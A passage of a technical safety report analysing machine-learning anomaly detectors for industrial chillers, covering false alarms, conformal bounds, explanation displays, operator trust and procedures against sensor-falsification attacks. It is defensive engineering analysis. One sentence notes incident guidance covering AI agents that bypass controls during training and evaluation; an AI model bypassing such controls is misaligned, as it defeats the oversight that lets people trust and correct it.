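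Some alarms also count as false only because of the scoring method. When Koistinen and colleagues inspected their detector's false alarms by hand, they found that many came just before an attack and were related to it. Excluding these cut the false-alarm count by 40 percent for the model that used sensor readings. An operator who checked the machine and found nothing wrong would also log such an early warning as false and trust the next alarm less.

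Alahmadi and colleagues open with a case that resembles the chiller scenario. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from Target, an American retailer. Target's new $1.6 million detection tool found the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had disabled a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but have no direct evidence of this.

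The interviews can't show how often false alarms cause analysts to miss real attacks, because the sample is small and mostly from British and other European centres, and participants described their own work from memory. The analysts' job is to judge alarms, whereas a chiller operator has to handle them while running a plant, so operators are probably more likely to neglect them.

### The case for fixing the detector

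Supporters of what might be called the alarm-quality view would say that this analysis blames the wrong party. In their view, the operators' distrust is well calibrated, and ordering them to answer every alarm would waste their time on checks that almost never find anything. The air traffic study suggests that competent people answer true alerts when a fair share of all alerts are true. Supporters would therefore conclude that the plant should buy a better detector or return the one it has.

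This argument is strong, and an analysis that ended with "retrain the operators" would deserve the criticism. How to fix the detector is less clear. The easiest fix is to raise the threshold, and the table shows the effect in a constructed example with one attack a year. The example assumes that scores for normal activity and scores for attacks each follow a bell curve of the same width. The last column also assumes that the share of alarms operators respond to equals the share that are true.

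| Normal scores above the threshold | False alarms a year | Attacks detected | Alarms that are true | Attacks detected and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,256 | 98% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 90% | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 74% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 54% | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 35% | 40% | 14% |

Engineers in safety-critical industries tend to set sensitive thresholds because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a missed danger. That reasoning holds if operators respond to the alarm. Once their trust in it depends on how often it has been right, the threshold that detects the most attacks leads to almost no responses, and a detector that misses two attacks in three does better.

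But on these assumptions, no threshold raises the last column above about 17 percent. To do better, the plant needs either a detector that separates attacks from normal operation more cleanly or another way for operators to tell true alarms from false ones, such as alarms graded by likelihood.

Changing what a detector measures can both reduce false alarms and catch more attacks, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. Koistinen and colleagues first chose a threshold by a standard measure of accuracy, which gave a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent and caught 15 of 41 attacks. When they scored sudden rises in the error instead of its level and set a new threshold, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent and the detector caught 20 attacks. It still missed more than half of the attacks, and the researchers say they prefer to let some go undetected to keep false alarms low.

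Their scoring responds to a rise in the error, so a short attack that stays in one place tends to produce a single alarm, with no repeats while the error remains high. This spares operators many repeated alarms, but an operator who dismisses the first may not get another.

### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

Some recent detectors come with a mathematical bound on false alarms. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) combine a reconstruction model with conformal prediction, which turns any score into a measure of how unusual it is. They did so because false alarms can overwhelm operators and cause needless shutdowns.

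Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the method. As with an ordinary threshold, engineers set aside some normal data and score it, but each new score then gets a p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of scores set aside and k is how many of them are at least as high as the new one. If n is 9,999 and k is 4, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below α, a level the engineer has chosen. The chance that a normal score sets off an alarm is then at most α, no matter how good the model is.

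This improves on picking a threshold by eye, because the plant can decide how many false alarms it will accept and hold the supplier to that limit. But the bound applies to each score, and Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that small risks add up over many scores. With α at 0.001 and a score every minute, the method permits the same 526 false alarms a year as before.

A very small α also requires a lot of data, because the smallest possible p-value from n normal scores is 1/(n + 1). For half of the chiller detector's alarms to be true, the plant could accept only about 0.9 false alarms a year, even if the detector still caught 90 percent of attacks. That requires an α of about one in 584,000, and therefore 584,000 minutes of normal scores, which is more than 13 months of data not used to fit the model. Koistinen and colleagues had six days of normal operation and could not enforce a rate below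 0.001.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the normal scores set aside and a new one were equally likely to come in any order, so the new score is no more likely than the others to be the highest. Plant data often break this condition. A score from a hot afternoon resembles the score from a minute earlier more than it resembles one from April, and as pumps wear and sensors age, this year's normal scores tend to be higher than last year's.

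Yuan and Zhang adjust the threshold as the data change, and report that this controls false alarms better in tests. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method for targeting a chosen alarm rate without assuming exchangeability. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which concerns false readings injected into city sensors, cites a proof that the standard method still gives a bound, though a somewhat weaker one, under many departures from exchangeability.

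However, a detector can keep its false-alarm rate low and still fail to detect attacks. When Koistinen and colleagues reset the threshold of their 2015 model using data from 2017, the false-alarm rate stayed low on data from 2019, but the model could no longer detect attacks effectively. A plant that monitored only the promised false-alarm rate would have seen no problem. The supplier should therefore have to report how well the detector catches test attacks every time it resets the threshold.

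### Alarms that an attacker provokes

The conformal bound applies only to scores from normal operation, so it does not limit the alarms an attacker provokes by disturbing the readings. Methods that relax the exchangeability assumption help little here, because they mainly address data that drift or depend on their own past, whereas an attacker can choose when the readings change and by how much.

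Some guarantees account for an attacker, but they depend on assumptions about the attacker's behavior. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) bounds its detector's false alarms for attackers who act intermittently instead of at successive steps. An STPA-Sec analysis should include such an assumption as a condition to challenge, because a real attacker need not behave that way.

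Koistinen and colleagues sensibly recommend treating a rise in alarms as a sign that the plant has drifted and the threshold needs resetting. However, provoked alarms would produce the same rise. An engineer who resets the threshold in response commits E-1, and software that adjusts it continuously could do the same without anyone deciding to. The constraint on the engineer must therefore also apply to the software, which must not loosen the threshold beyond a set limit until someone has checked the readings by a separate path.

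The supplier and the operators would disagree about whether a provoked alarm is false. The supplier would say that the detector correctly found abnormal readings, so the guarantee still holds. The operator would find the chiller running perfectly and log another false alarm. Both are right, but the log omits the most important fact, that somebody has tampered with the data. The plant should therefore keep a separate record of every alarm for which the machine was healthy but the readings did not match its actual state, and send those alarms to whoever investigates intrusions. A burst of them may be the only warning the plant gets before the attack on the compressor begins.

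## Whether explanations and displays correct misplaced trust

In the August scenario, the detector raised a correct alarm and the operator blamed the weather. The alarm list showed only a time and a score, which looked much like those from any hot afternoon in July. If the screen had also shown which readings were abnormal, the operator might have noticed something heat could not explain. A better display could correct misplaced trust by giving operators grounds to believe or doubt each alarm separately.

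### The case for explanation

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The simplest one ranks sensors by their squared errors, which the detector has already computed and added up to get its score. If the squared errors of thirty sensors add up to 90, and discharge pressure contributes 36 and motor current 27, those two account for 70 percent of the total. The operator can compare the two readings with gauges on the machine, or tell a colleague where to look.

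An explanation can also give the operator good reason to distrust an alarm. If it shows that the largest error comes from a flow meter that technicians are replacing, the operator can dismiss that alarm and still take the next one seriously.

This approach suits plants better than office networks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, note that each input to a plant's detector corresponds to a physical component, so the ranking shows operators where to investigate without further interpretation. Explanations might also encourage plants to use learned detectors, since a poster by the same team, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, lists low trust among the obstacles to adoption.

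### How often attribution finds the right component

Fung and colleagues tested whether attribution identifies the component that an attacker has manipulated. They used 47 attacks on two water systems in Singapore, which included 67 manipulations because some attacks altered more than one component. Another 89 manipulations came from a simulated chemical plant. They fitted five detectors, two statistical models and three neural networks, and ranked the components by error when each detector first raised an alarm.

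| Detector | Right component ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR (statistical) | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| CNN (neural network) | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU (neural network) | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM (neural network) | 24% | 55% | 66% |

An earlier study used the few largest errors to locate eight of the ten attacks it evaluated, but its dataset contained 32 attacks. On average, the neural networks placed the right component 14 to 19 percent of the way down the list. In a list of thirty chiller readings, that would be about fourth to sixth place. More elaborate methods, which alter the inputs or trace the model's internal calculations, did no better at the moment of the alarm.

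Timing explains part of this. In one attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but that sensor's error was too small to set off an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had responded to the false value and many readings had drifted. An alarm can also come too early, when the model's input is still mostly normal data. When the researchers started the input exactly when the attack began, the best method moved the right component from 25 percent of the way down the list to 11 percent for one network. Operators cannot do this because they do not know when an attack began.

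Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones. The elaborate methods also did badly on components that are simply on or off, such as valves, placing them a quarter to a third of the way down the list even with the best timing. A pump's on/off status is also this kind of input, and in the case that Khan and Madnick cite, repeated loading and unloading of the pumps destroyed a chiller.

Combining several methods gave better rankings than any single one, especially 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. A chiller operator could wait half a minute for a better explanation, but that would be too late for a generator that overexcitation can destroy in 12 seconds.

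Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners to rate sample explanations from 1 to 5. Among explanations roughly as accurate as the combined method's, a list of 20 components out of 34 scored 3.14, "moderately useful", and a list of five scored 2.57. Participants preferred a longer list that was less likely to omit the right component. For the chiller detector, however, 20 components would be two-thirds of its readings, which would hardly narrow the search. Most of the seven worked in security or engineering, and the only one with an operating role supervised operators of unmanned vehicles, so the ratings are weak evidence about control rooms.

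### Two systems built for operators

Researchers at the University of Bristol built WaXAI, which adds explanations to learned alarms, and tested it on data from one of the same water systems. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they combined two detectors with four explanation methods and presented the work at a workshop in July 2024. Together, the detectors flagged 40 of 41 attacks. The detector that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. The researchers recommend using both, but a plant that did so would get the false alarms from each. The article gives no figure for how often the explanations were right and describes no test with operators, so the evidence for WaXAI's detection is stronger than the evidence for its explanations.

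Power-plant operators evaluated a dashboard that the engineering company ABB developed with LEAG, a German power producer. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes the work at a 900-megawatt unit at Boxberg, where four or five operators are on duty in the control room. The team fitted a reconstruction model to historical plant data. To explain each anomaly, the dashboard shows similar past anomalies, each sensor's share of the error, the actual trend beside the expected one, and any conventional alarms from the same period.

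In September 2023 the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. All five found the dashboard very helpful. They rated the chart of each sensor's share highest, because it would help them direct a colleague to the fault. Most rated the comparison of trends "absolutely helpful". They agreed that the software should only alert them and never intervene. One suggested adding a threshold line that each operator could adjust, so that nobody would need to watch the dashboard constantly.

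These ratings show that operators wanted the information, but not that it improved their judgement, because the dashboard ran on stored data and nobody asked the operators to separate true alarms from false ones. The chart they liked best uses the simple ranking by error, which put the right component first in fewer than 40 percent of the manipulations that Fung and colleagues' detectors caught. This ranking may do better on ordinary faults, and pointing to a sensor near the fault may be enough to send someone to the right machine.

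Such a chart could mislead an operator during the August attack. In this constructed case, each compressor speed is normal in itself, so the largest errors are likely to be in the refrigerant pressures, which lag behind the speed. The largest errors were also in these pressures throughout July, when heat was the cause. An operator who sees "refrigerant pressure" at the top of the list will therefore be more confident that the weather is to blame. The comparison of trends would be more useful, because it would have shown the pressure staying above the expected line in July and would show it repeatedly crossing that line in August. The constraint is that the display must show how readings depart from normal over time, as well as which ones do.

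Operators at Boxberg were most concerned about a button for rejecting an anomaly. They feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything, and that the software would then stop showing true anomalies. For the chiller plant, this suggests another unsafe control action:

- **O-5:** The operator labels an alarm false while the compressor's speed is swinging between its limits [H-1].

If the supplier uses that label in the next refit, the model may learn to classify the attack as normal. The supplier therefore must not refit the model on operators' labels until the plant engineer has compared a sample of the readings with measurements from outside the plant network.

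### Methods since 2024

Researchers have since tried to make attribution reflect the way that plant readings depend on each other. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, test each sensor by asking what it would normally have read, given the others. The software finds past normal periods in which the other readings were similar, substitutes the sensor's values from those periods, and measures how far the score falls:

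φⱼ = (1/K) × Σ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j replaced)]

Here f is the detector's score, W is the stretch of data being examined, and the sum runs over K similar normal periods. If the score is 9 and replacing the discharge pressure lowers it to 2 on average, the pressure accounts for 7. On a hot day, the comparison would be with other hot days, if the plant's normal data contain any.

Mishra and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods on data from one of the same water systems and on a second benchmark, and also applied their method to monitoring data from a blast furnace. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) claims a much larger improvement, with 94.3 percent attribution accuracy against 67.8 percent for the best alternative. But Fung and colleagues found that the right component was ranked first at most 39 percent of the time, well below even the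 67.8 percent, so the two studies may have measured different things. The 94.3 percent figure would need independent testing before a plant relied on it.

Other work changes the form of the explanation. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) looks for disruptions in how sensors influence each other, rather than for abnormal sensors. In August this could produce the explanation "pressure no longer follows speed", which heat alone would not explain. The framework has not yet been validated on real industrial systems. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) also uses dependencies between components, and illustrates the method on one attack in which a false low reading makes a tank overflow. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses a language model to compare readings with rules about how sensors and equipment normally relate,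 then write a short explanation. An operator could read a sentence faster than a chart, but a fluent sentence can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### Explanations that persuade

A study of security analysts provides some evidence of this danger. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept explained outputs, even at lower accuracy, when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If people behave this way, a convincing explanation will increase compliance with false alarms as well as true ones.

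The finding concerns what people said they would accept. The interviews contain little detail to support it, apart from one analyst who thought extra information that was 60 percent accurate could still save time about 60 percent of the time. That analyst expected to learn from experience when the tool was wrong, but a chiller operator who sees at most one real attack a year would have little chance to do so.

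Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with the amount of explanation up to a point, then falls as the detail becomes confusing. In a pilot, analysts who saw explanations adapted to their role matched their trust to the model's confidence 82 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw basic explanations. They do not report the pilot's sample size. Trust that matches the model's confidence is also misplaced when the model is confident but wrong.

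People can make good decisions without being able to explain them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own centre and asked whether each was a true or false alarm, and why. Of the 72 answers, 60 (83 percent) classified the case correctly, but only 22 (31 percent) also gave a correct explanation. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who always answered "false" would have scored 67 percent. In one case, software developers' legitimate traffic had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called it false, but only one gave a correct explanation.

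The alarms came from ordinary rules and the analysts could not use AI, so the study did not test machine explanations. It does suggest a use for better displays. Analysts often complained of missing information that was available in the logs or a database, but they had only about five minutes for each case. A display that put the relevant facts beside the alarm would have saved them the search. The results also apply to shift handovers. An operator who correctly dismisses an alarm but logs the wrong reason could mislead the next shift when another alarm occurs, as the July entries reading "heat" could have done.

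These analysts resemble plant operators in some ways. Both groups face many false alarms and have little time, and the centre that Moosmann and colleagues studied monitors industrial controllers as well as office computers. But a plant operator can often check an explanation against a physical machine. One field operator at Boxberg said that someone standing beside an engine can hear when it is running strangely. Such checks should make a wrong explanation easier to catch in a plant, if the operator goes to look. They should help little if the operator accepts the explanation at the desk, and that mistake may stop a chiller.

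### Telling true alarms from false ones

A display corrects misplaced trust only if operators respond differently to true and false alarms after seeing it. On the earlier figures, the chiller detector raises about 526 false alarms and 0.9 true ones a year. Suppose operators respond to 10 percent of alarms, and a persuasive display raises this to 50 percent for both kinds. They would then respond to about 210 more false alarms and 0.36 more attacks a year, which would save $180,000 if each response to an attack saves a $500,000 compressor.

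If operators respond by stopping the chiller, at $5,000 a time, the extra responses to false alarms would cost more than $1 million. If they respond with a $100 check at the machine, the extra responses would cost about $21,000 and the display would pay for itself. But requiring operators to check every alarm would achieve more without any display. A display that raised the response rate to 50 percent for true alarms and left it at 10 percent for false ones would bring the same benefit at no extra cost.

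An explanation could justify stopping the chiller, as a second reading could in the earlier calculation. With 526 false alarms to 0.9 true ones, the explanation "pressure no longer follows speed" would have to be about six times as likely to accompany a true alarm as a false one to justify a stop. The plant can count how often this explanation accompanies false alarms, but it would have to estimate the rate for true alarms from test faults, which may not resemble a real attack.

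### Other display constraints

Some useful displays do not explain individual alarms. The scenarios in this table are all constructed.

| Constraint on the display | Scenario it blocks |
|---|---|
| Show when the detector last received data and last recognised a test fault | The detector stops at midnight, and the operator takes its silence as normal |
| List the hazards the detector covers and those it cannot detect | The operator skips a round because the detector "would catch anything wrong with the compressor" |
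| Give alarms of different likelihood different grades, each with its own response | The operator ignores a strong alarm because the weak ones are nearly always false |
| Give learned alarms their own list and sound, apart from safety alarms | Someone mutes the detector and silences the alarm for low oil pressure too |

**Health and coverage.** The first constraint requires a test fault because a light that shows only that the software is running would miss a detector running on stale data. The coverage list should come from tests, not from the supplier's brochure. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes work at RWTH Aachen University on why industrial detectors fall short of the broad coverage that vendors promise. Instead of staying blank, the chiller's panel could read "no abnormality found in oil or refrigerant; critical speeds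 not covered", which would have given the night-shift operator a reason to make the round.

**Graded alarms.** In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues proposed likelihood alarms, which show the operator how likely it is that something is wrong instead of only turning on or off. With the thresholds from the previous section's constructed example, the detector could give a lower-grade alarm when a score passes the level that one normal score in 1,000 exceeds, and an urgent alarm when it passes the level that one in 100,000 exceeds.

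| Grade | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Alarms that are true | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 5 | 0.54 | 9% | Stop the chiller |
| Lower | 521 | 0.36 | 0.07% | Check at the machine |

The detector still catches 90 percent of attacks, but the operator no longer has to treat all its alarms alike. The probability of an attack after an urgent alarm is well above the 1 percent at which a stop is worthwhile. A lower-grade alarm doesn't justify a stop, but ignoring it would cost about $345 on average, more than the $100 cost of checking it.

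The grades help only if the plant assigns a response to each one. If operators answered alarms in proportion to how often they were true, they would respond to only about 5 percent of attacks, no more than if the engineer had raised the threshold. The grades could also fail in a heat wave, when normal operation might produce urgent alarms every afternoon. Since nobody knows how often attacks happen, the label should state how rarely normal operation produces such a score, not the probability of an attack.

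If machine-learning alarms and safety alarms share a list, operators who learn to ignore one kind may start to ignore the other. But if the detector has its own screen, operators might not look at it. The operators at Boxberg suggested a separate screen, or one they could call up when an alarm came, because their existing screens were full. A reasonable compromise is to show the machine-learning alarm, with its own colour and sound, on a screen that operators already watch, and to put the charts elsewhere.

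### When there is no alarm to explain

Most of these displays would have been useless on the night shift when the attacker held the compressor at a critical speed, because the detector raised no alarm and the operator did not suspect an attack. Fung and colleagues found that the elaborate attribution methods located the right component about as well in missed attacks as in detected ones, if the input began at the start of the attack. They suggest applying these methods to stored data after an incident, which could help an investigator who already suspects an attack.

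The operator could also have called up the chart of actual and expected readings without waiting for an alarm, but the chart would probably have reassured the operator. The model could not distinguish this compressor from one that was starting up, so the two lines would have stayed close together. Only the coverage list addresses this scenario, and only if the supplier has found the gap.

Falsified readings distort the explanation too, because the software computes it from the same values as the score. If an attacker falsifies readings to trigger an alarm, the chart will list real sensors and show a clear departure from normal, which could persuade a careful operator to stop a healthy chiller (O-2). The separate vibration sensor proposed earlier would also help here if the chart included its reading.

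## Procedures, training and independent checks

The night-shift operator skipped a round while the detector was silent, and the August operator acknowledged an alarm from the desk without looking at the machine. Both skipped the check because no rule required it. Procedures that require these checks are easy to write, but people soon stop following one that takes more time than the shift can spare.

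### What the agencies advise

The main official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries. Its advice is voluntary. Operational technology means the equipment and software that run physical processes. One of the document's examples is a model that, like the chiller detector, looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators.

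CISA warns about both habits that an attacker could exploit. Operators who depend on AI may miss safety information when the AI does, and may lose the skill to run equipment without the AI. Alarm errors can distract operators, cause needless downtime and lead to further human error. CISA lists manipulation of the AI as a separate risk. In an STPA-Sec analysis, analysts would connect manipulation to these habits by asking how an attacker gains from each one.

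Several recommendations apply directly to the chiller plant:

- Train operators to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.
- Find out when the system gives inaccurate results, and compare its false positives with the base rate of true ones.
- Set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems.
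- Add attacks on the AI, and failures of the AI, to incident plans and safety procedures.

The base-rate comparison is especially useful because ordinary audits of alarm load leave it out. For the chiller detector, the comparison is 526 false alarms to 0.9 true ones. The guidance leaves the acceptable numbers to each plant. In its worked example, a fictional model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the plant requires erroneous alarms to be "rare" without saying how rare. The only risk listed in the example is replacing equipment too early, which a false alarm could cause. The example also includes a requirement for reliable detection but does not discuss what happens if the model misses a failure.

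### Newer guidance on isolation

Much of the official guidance from 2026 addresses a different problem, how to keep a plant running while it is cut off from other networks. In May, CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks organisations to prepare to disconnect from business and third-party networks and to practise replacing systems or running them by hand, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026). On 28 July, CISA (2026) and Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), published joint advice on isolating vital systems. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages US water utilities to test a graduated isolation plan periodically and keep a hard copy offline. Khan and Madnick recommended a paper copy of the critical speeds for the same reason.

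Isolating the chiller plant from the network would only partly protect it, because isolation stops new commands from outside but leaves the altered critical speeds in the drive. If the supplier runs the detector in its own cloud, isolation also switches the detector off, and an operator who doesn't know this may take the lack of alarms to mean that the plant is running normally. The December guidance suggests asking vendors whether their systems can work on site without a constant connection. The isolation plan should also state whether the detector will keep working, and someone must tell the operators when it stops.

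None of this replaces the December document, which ExecutiveGov still listed among the relevant federal efforts when it reported new advice from the US National Security Agency on "zero trust", a policy of verifying every user, device and communication. Verification can show that a reading came from the right controller, but not what an operator should conclude when a detector raises no alarm. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes practices that cover AI agents that bypass controls during training and evaluation, so they do not apply to plant alarms.

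### What practitioners find difficult

Official advice assumes that someone at the plant can work out what an alarm means. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems and found that they often struggle with tasks other than detection, including diagnosis.

The researchers' earlier poster divides alarm work into three stages: setting up the detection system before an incident, diagnosing and responding to alarms during one, and managing and improving the alarm system afterwards, for example by using alarm data to revise the rules. Learned detectors mainly serve the first stage, so Fung and colleagues propose AI tools for the other two. In the chiller plant, the operator does the second stage alone at night, and the plant engineer does the third. A detector that adds alarms without helping to diagnose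 them increases the work in the second stage, where practitioners already have trouble.

Practitioners also reported limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works. This is sensible, but the chiller plant would need to design its pilot carefully. A pilot in April would have ended before the heat wave and made the detector look excellent. Even a year-long pilot might include no attack and so reveal little about what the detector misses. The pilot should therefore include a summer and hidden test faults, and the plant should not cut any rounds during it.

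The interviews support the claim that diagnosis is hard, but they do not show how operators on shift behave. The participants included engineers, vendors and consultants.

### Constraints for the chiller plant

The constraints in this table were written for this report. Some build on the guidance or on Khan and Madnick's proposals, but no published analysis contains the full set.

| | Constraint | Belief it corrects |
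|---|---|---|
| **P-1** | The operator or a stand-in makes every scheduled round of the chillers, whether or not there has been an alarm | "No alarm means the compressor is within its limits" |
| **P-2** | Before dismissing an alarm, the operator takes a reading at the machine with an instrument that is not connected to the plant network | "The screen looks normal, so the alarm is false" |
| **P-3** | Muting lasts 15 minutes, after which any unanswered alarm sounds. A third mute in one shift needs the plant engineer's approval | "It is only the heat again" |
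| **P-4** | Every alarm has a named owner until that person records its cause and the evidence for it | "Someone else is dealing with it" |
| **P-5** | The operator reports any mismatch between the instrument and the screen to the security team, which tells the operator about any suspected intrusion | "The machine is healthy, so there is nothing to report" |
| **P-6** | Operators practise with a detector that has stopped, one that misses a fault and one that raises an alarm on a healthy chiller | "I would notice if the detector were wrong" |
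| **P-7** | If the detector fails a set test, the plant engineer takes it out of use and restores every check it replaced | "It is still running, so it still protects us" |

For P-2, the instrument could be a hand-held vibration meter. It has to measure the relevant hazard, since a thermometer would not detect a critical speed.

P-2 also changes the procedure that Khan and Madnick proposed, in which the operator shuts the chiller down if two speed readings disagree. Under that procedure, an attacker who could falsify the screen could stop a healthy chiller by making the readings disagree (O-2). It is safer for the operator to act on the hand-held reading, which nobody can alter through the network, and to stop the chiller if that reading shows danger or there is no time to take it. Because the operator would then rely heavily on one meter, they should test it at the start of each shift.

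### Owners and handovers

Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, a guide based on ISA-18.2, advises plants to review each alarm's purpose, priority and required response. This works well for an oil-pressure alarm, which has one meaning. A learned detector may raise the same alarm for a worn bearing, a heat wave or an attack, so the plant cannot specify the alarm's meaning in advance, though it can specify who has to find the cause.

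Under P-4, the operator on shift is initially responsible for the alarm. Typing "heat" at the desk would not close it without a reading from the machine. If the operator cannot find a cause, the alarm is assigned by name to the plant engineer. The engineer approves the detector's threshold, so it is useful for them to do some of the work that a bad threshold creates.

The handover to the security team is harder because each side sees different evidence. For *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 52 security professionals who work with industrial control systems. All 32 participants in the first of two surveys rated network traffic highly important as evidence, while data from field devices was volatile and hard to integrate. The second survey found poor communication between security and manufacturing teams. *A Comparative Study of SOC Models for OT* notes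 that security centres covering both office and plant networks must reconcile different priorities.

An alarm on a healthy chiller may be the security team's best evidence of tampering, as with the provoked alarms discussed earlier. The operator's report under P-5 should therefore include the time, both readings and the name of the person who took them.

The security team also has information that affects the operator's decisions. If it finds an intruder on the plant network, the absence of an alarm becomes much weaker evidence that the chillers are safe, because the intruder may have falsified the detector's inputs. The operator will not get an alarm about the intrusion, so the team must telephone the control room before it finishes investigating. The operator should then make extra checks at the machines.

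The operator must not wait for the security team before stopping a chiller that is in danger. Security analysts may want to keep a compromised controller running while they collect evidence, so the procedure should give the operator the final say over the machine.

### Workload

The estimates below assume 12 operators and the earlier rate of 526 false alarms a year.

| Constraint | Assumed time | Hours a year |
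|---|---|---|
| **P-1** | 15 minutes every two hours | 1,095 |
| **P-2** | 10 minutes for each alarm | 88 |
| **P-4** | 5 minutes for each alarm | 44 |
| **P-6** | Two hours a quarter for each operator | 96 |

The other constraints take little time until something goes wrong. The rounds make up most of the total, but they were part of the job before the plant bought the detector, which does not replace them. The rest adds 228 hours a year, or less than 40 minutes a day, which a plant could probably absorb.

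Annual totals don't show how much work can fall in a single shift. If the detector raised six alarms during an eight-hour shift in July, P-2 and P-4 would take 90 minutes and the rounds another hour. An operator who also had to start a boiler would skip something. The plant could let one check at the machine cover a run of similar alarms, but for an hour at most, because an attack could begin during the run. If the alarms in a shift exceed a set number, management must send a second person or ask the engineer to apply P-7.

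The rounds also look expensive as a defence against one hazard. At the earlier invented cost of $100 each, 4,380 rounds a year would cost $438,000, nearly the price of a compressor. The vibration sensor proposed earlier, with its own fixed alarm, would detect a critical speed at far lower cost, so the plant should rely on rounds for hazards that no separate sensor covers.

### Time to act

A check after an alarm protects the machine only if

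t_alarm + t_notice + t_check + t_stop < t_damage

The terms on the left are how long the detector takes to raise the alarm, how long the operator takes to notice it, and how long the check and the shutdown take. The term on the right is the time from the start of the attack until serious damage.

Suppose the compressor in the August scenario would fail after 40 minutes of swinging speed. The detector took 4 minutes to raise the alarm. With the sound on, an operator might notice the alarm in 1 minute, spend 10 checking the machine and stop it in 2, for a total of 17 minutes. In the scenario, nobody noticed the alarm for 25 minutes, so even an operator who then made the check would have taken 41 minutes and lost the compressor. With P-3, muting adds at most 15 minutes, for a total of at most 32 minutes.

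Rounds can miss a fault until after it has caused damage. If damage takes 90 minutes and rounds come every two hours, a round will catch three-quarters of faults that begin at random times. An attacker who knows the timetable may instead start a fault just after a round. To catch every fault in time, the interval between rounds must be shorter than the time to damage by at least the time needed to stop the machine.

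Some hazards leave no time for a check. Oil at the wrong pressure can destroy a compressor in a few minutes, and the operator may need longer than that to walk there. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a 2026 workshop on AI incidents similarly warned that automated attacks may move faster than human responders. For such hazards, the plant needs an automatic shutdown or a rule to stop first and check afterwards. Stopping first for every machine-learning alarm would cost about $2.6 million a year in needless stops. If the detector graded its alarms as described earlier and the rule covered only the urgent ones, the cost would be under $30,000 a year.

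### Taking the detector out of use

To set a threshold for reverting to non-AI systems, the plant has to choose what to measure. Counting false alarms is not enough, because a detector that missed every attack could pass, so P-7 also needs test faults. For example, the detector might have to catch at least eight of ten test faults for each hazard it is meant to cover. A detector that catches 90 percent of such faults would pass about 93 percent of the time, and one that catches half would pass about 5 percent. The result would still not show how the detector performs against an attacker who avoids the tested patterns.

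The decision to revert can itself be unsafe:

- **E-2:** The plant engineer takes the detector out of use without restoring the checks it replaced, while a compressor is running at a critical speed [H-1].

An attacker might provoke false alarms to force a reversion. Reverting must therefore increase the number of checks at the machines, and the engineer must send the security team the alarms that led to the decision.

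The chiller plant also needs to keep its conventional alarms as a fallback, even if it follows CISA's suggestion that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as processes mature. In the night-shift scenario, the only alarm that went off was a simple one on oil temperature.

### Skills and running by hand

Losing the detector is a small emergency if the rest of the control system still works, because the operator goes back to the conventional alarms and rounds. Losing the distributed control system is much worse. Staff then have to set valves and compressor speeds by hand and read gauges at each machine.

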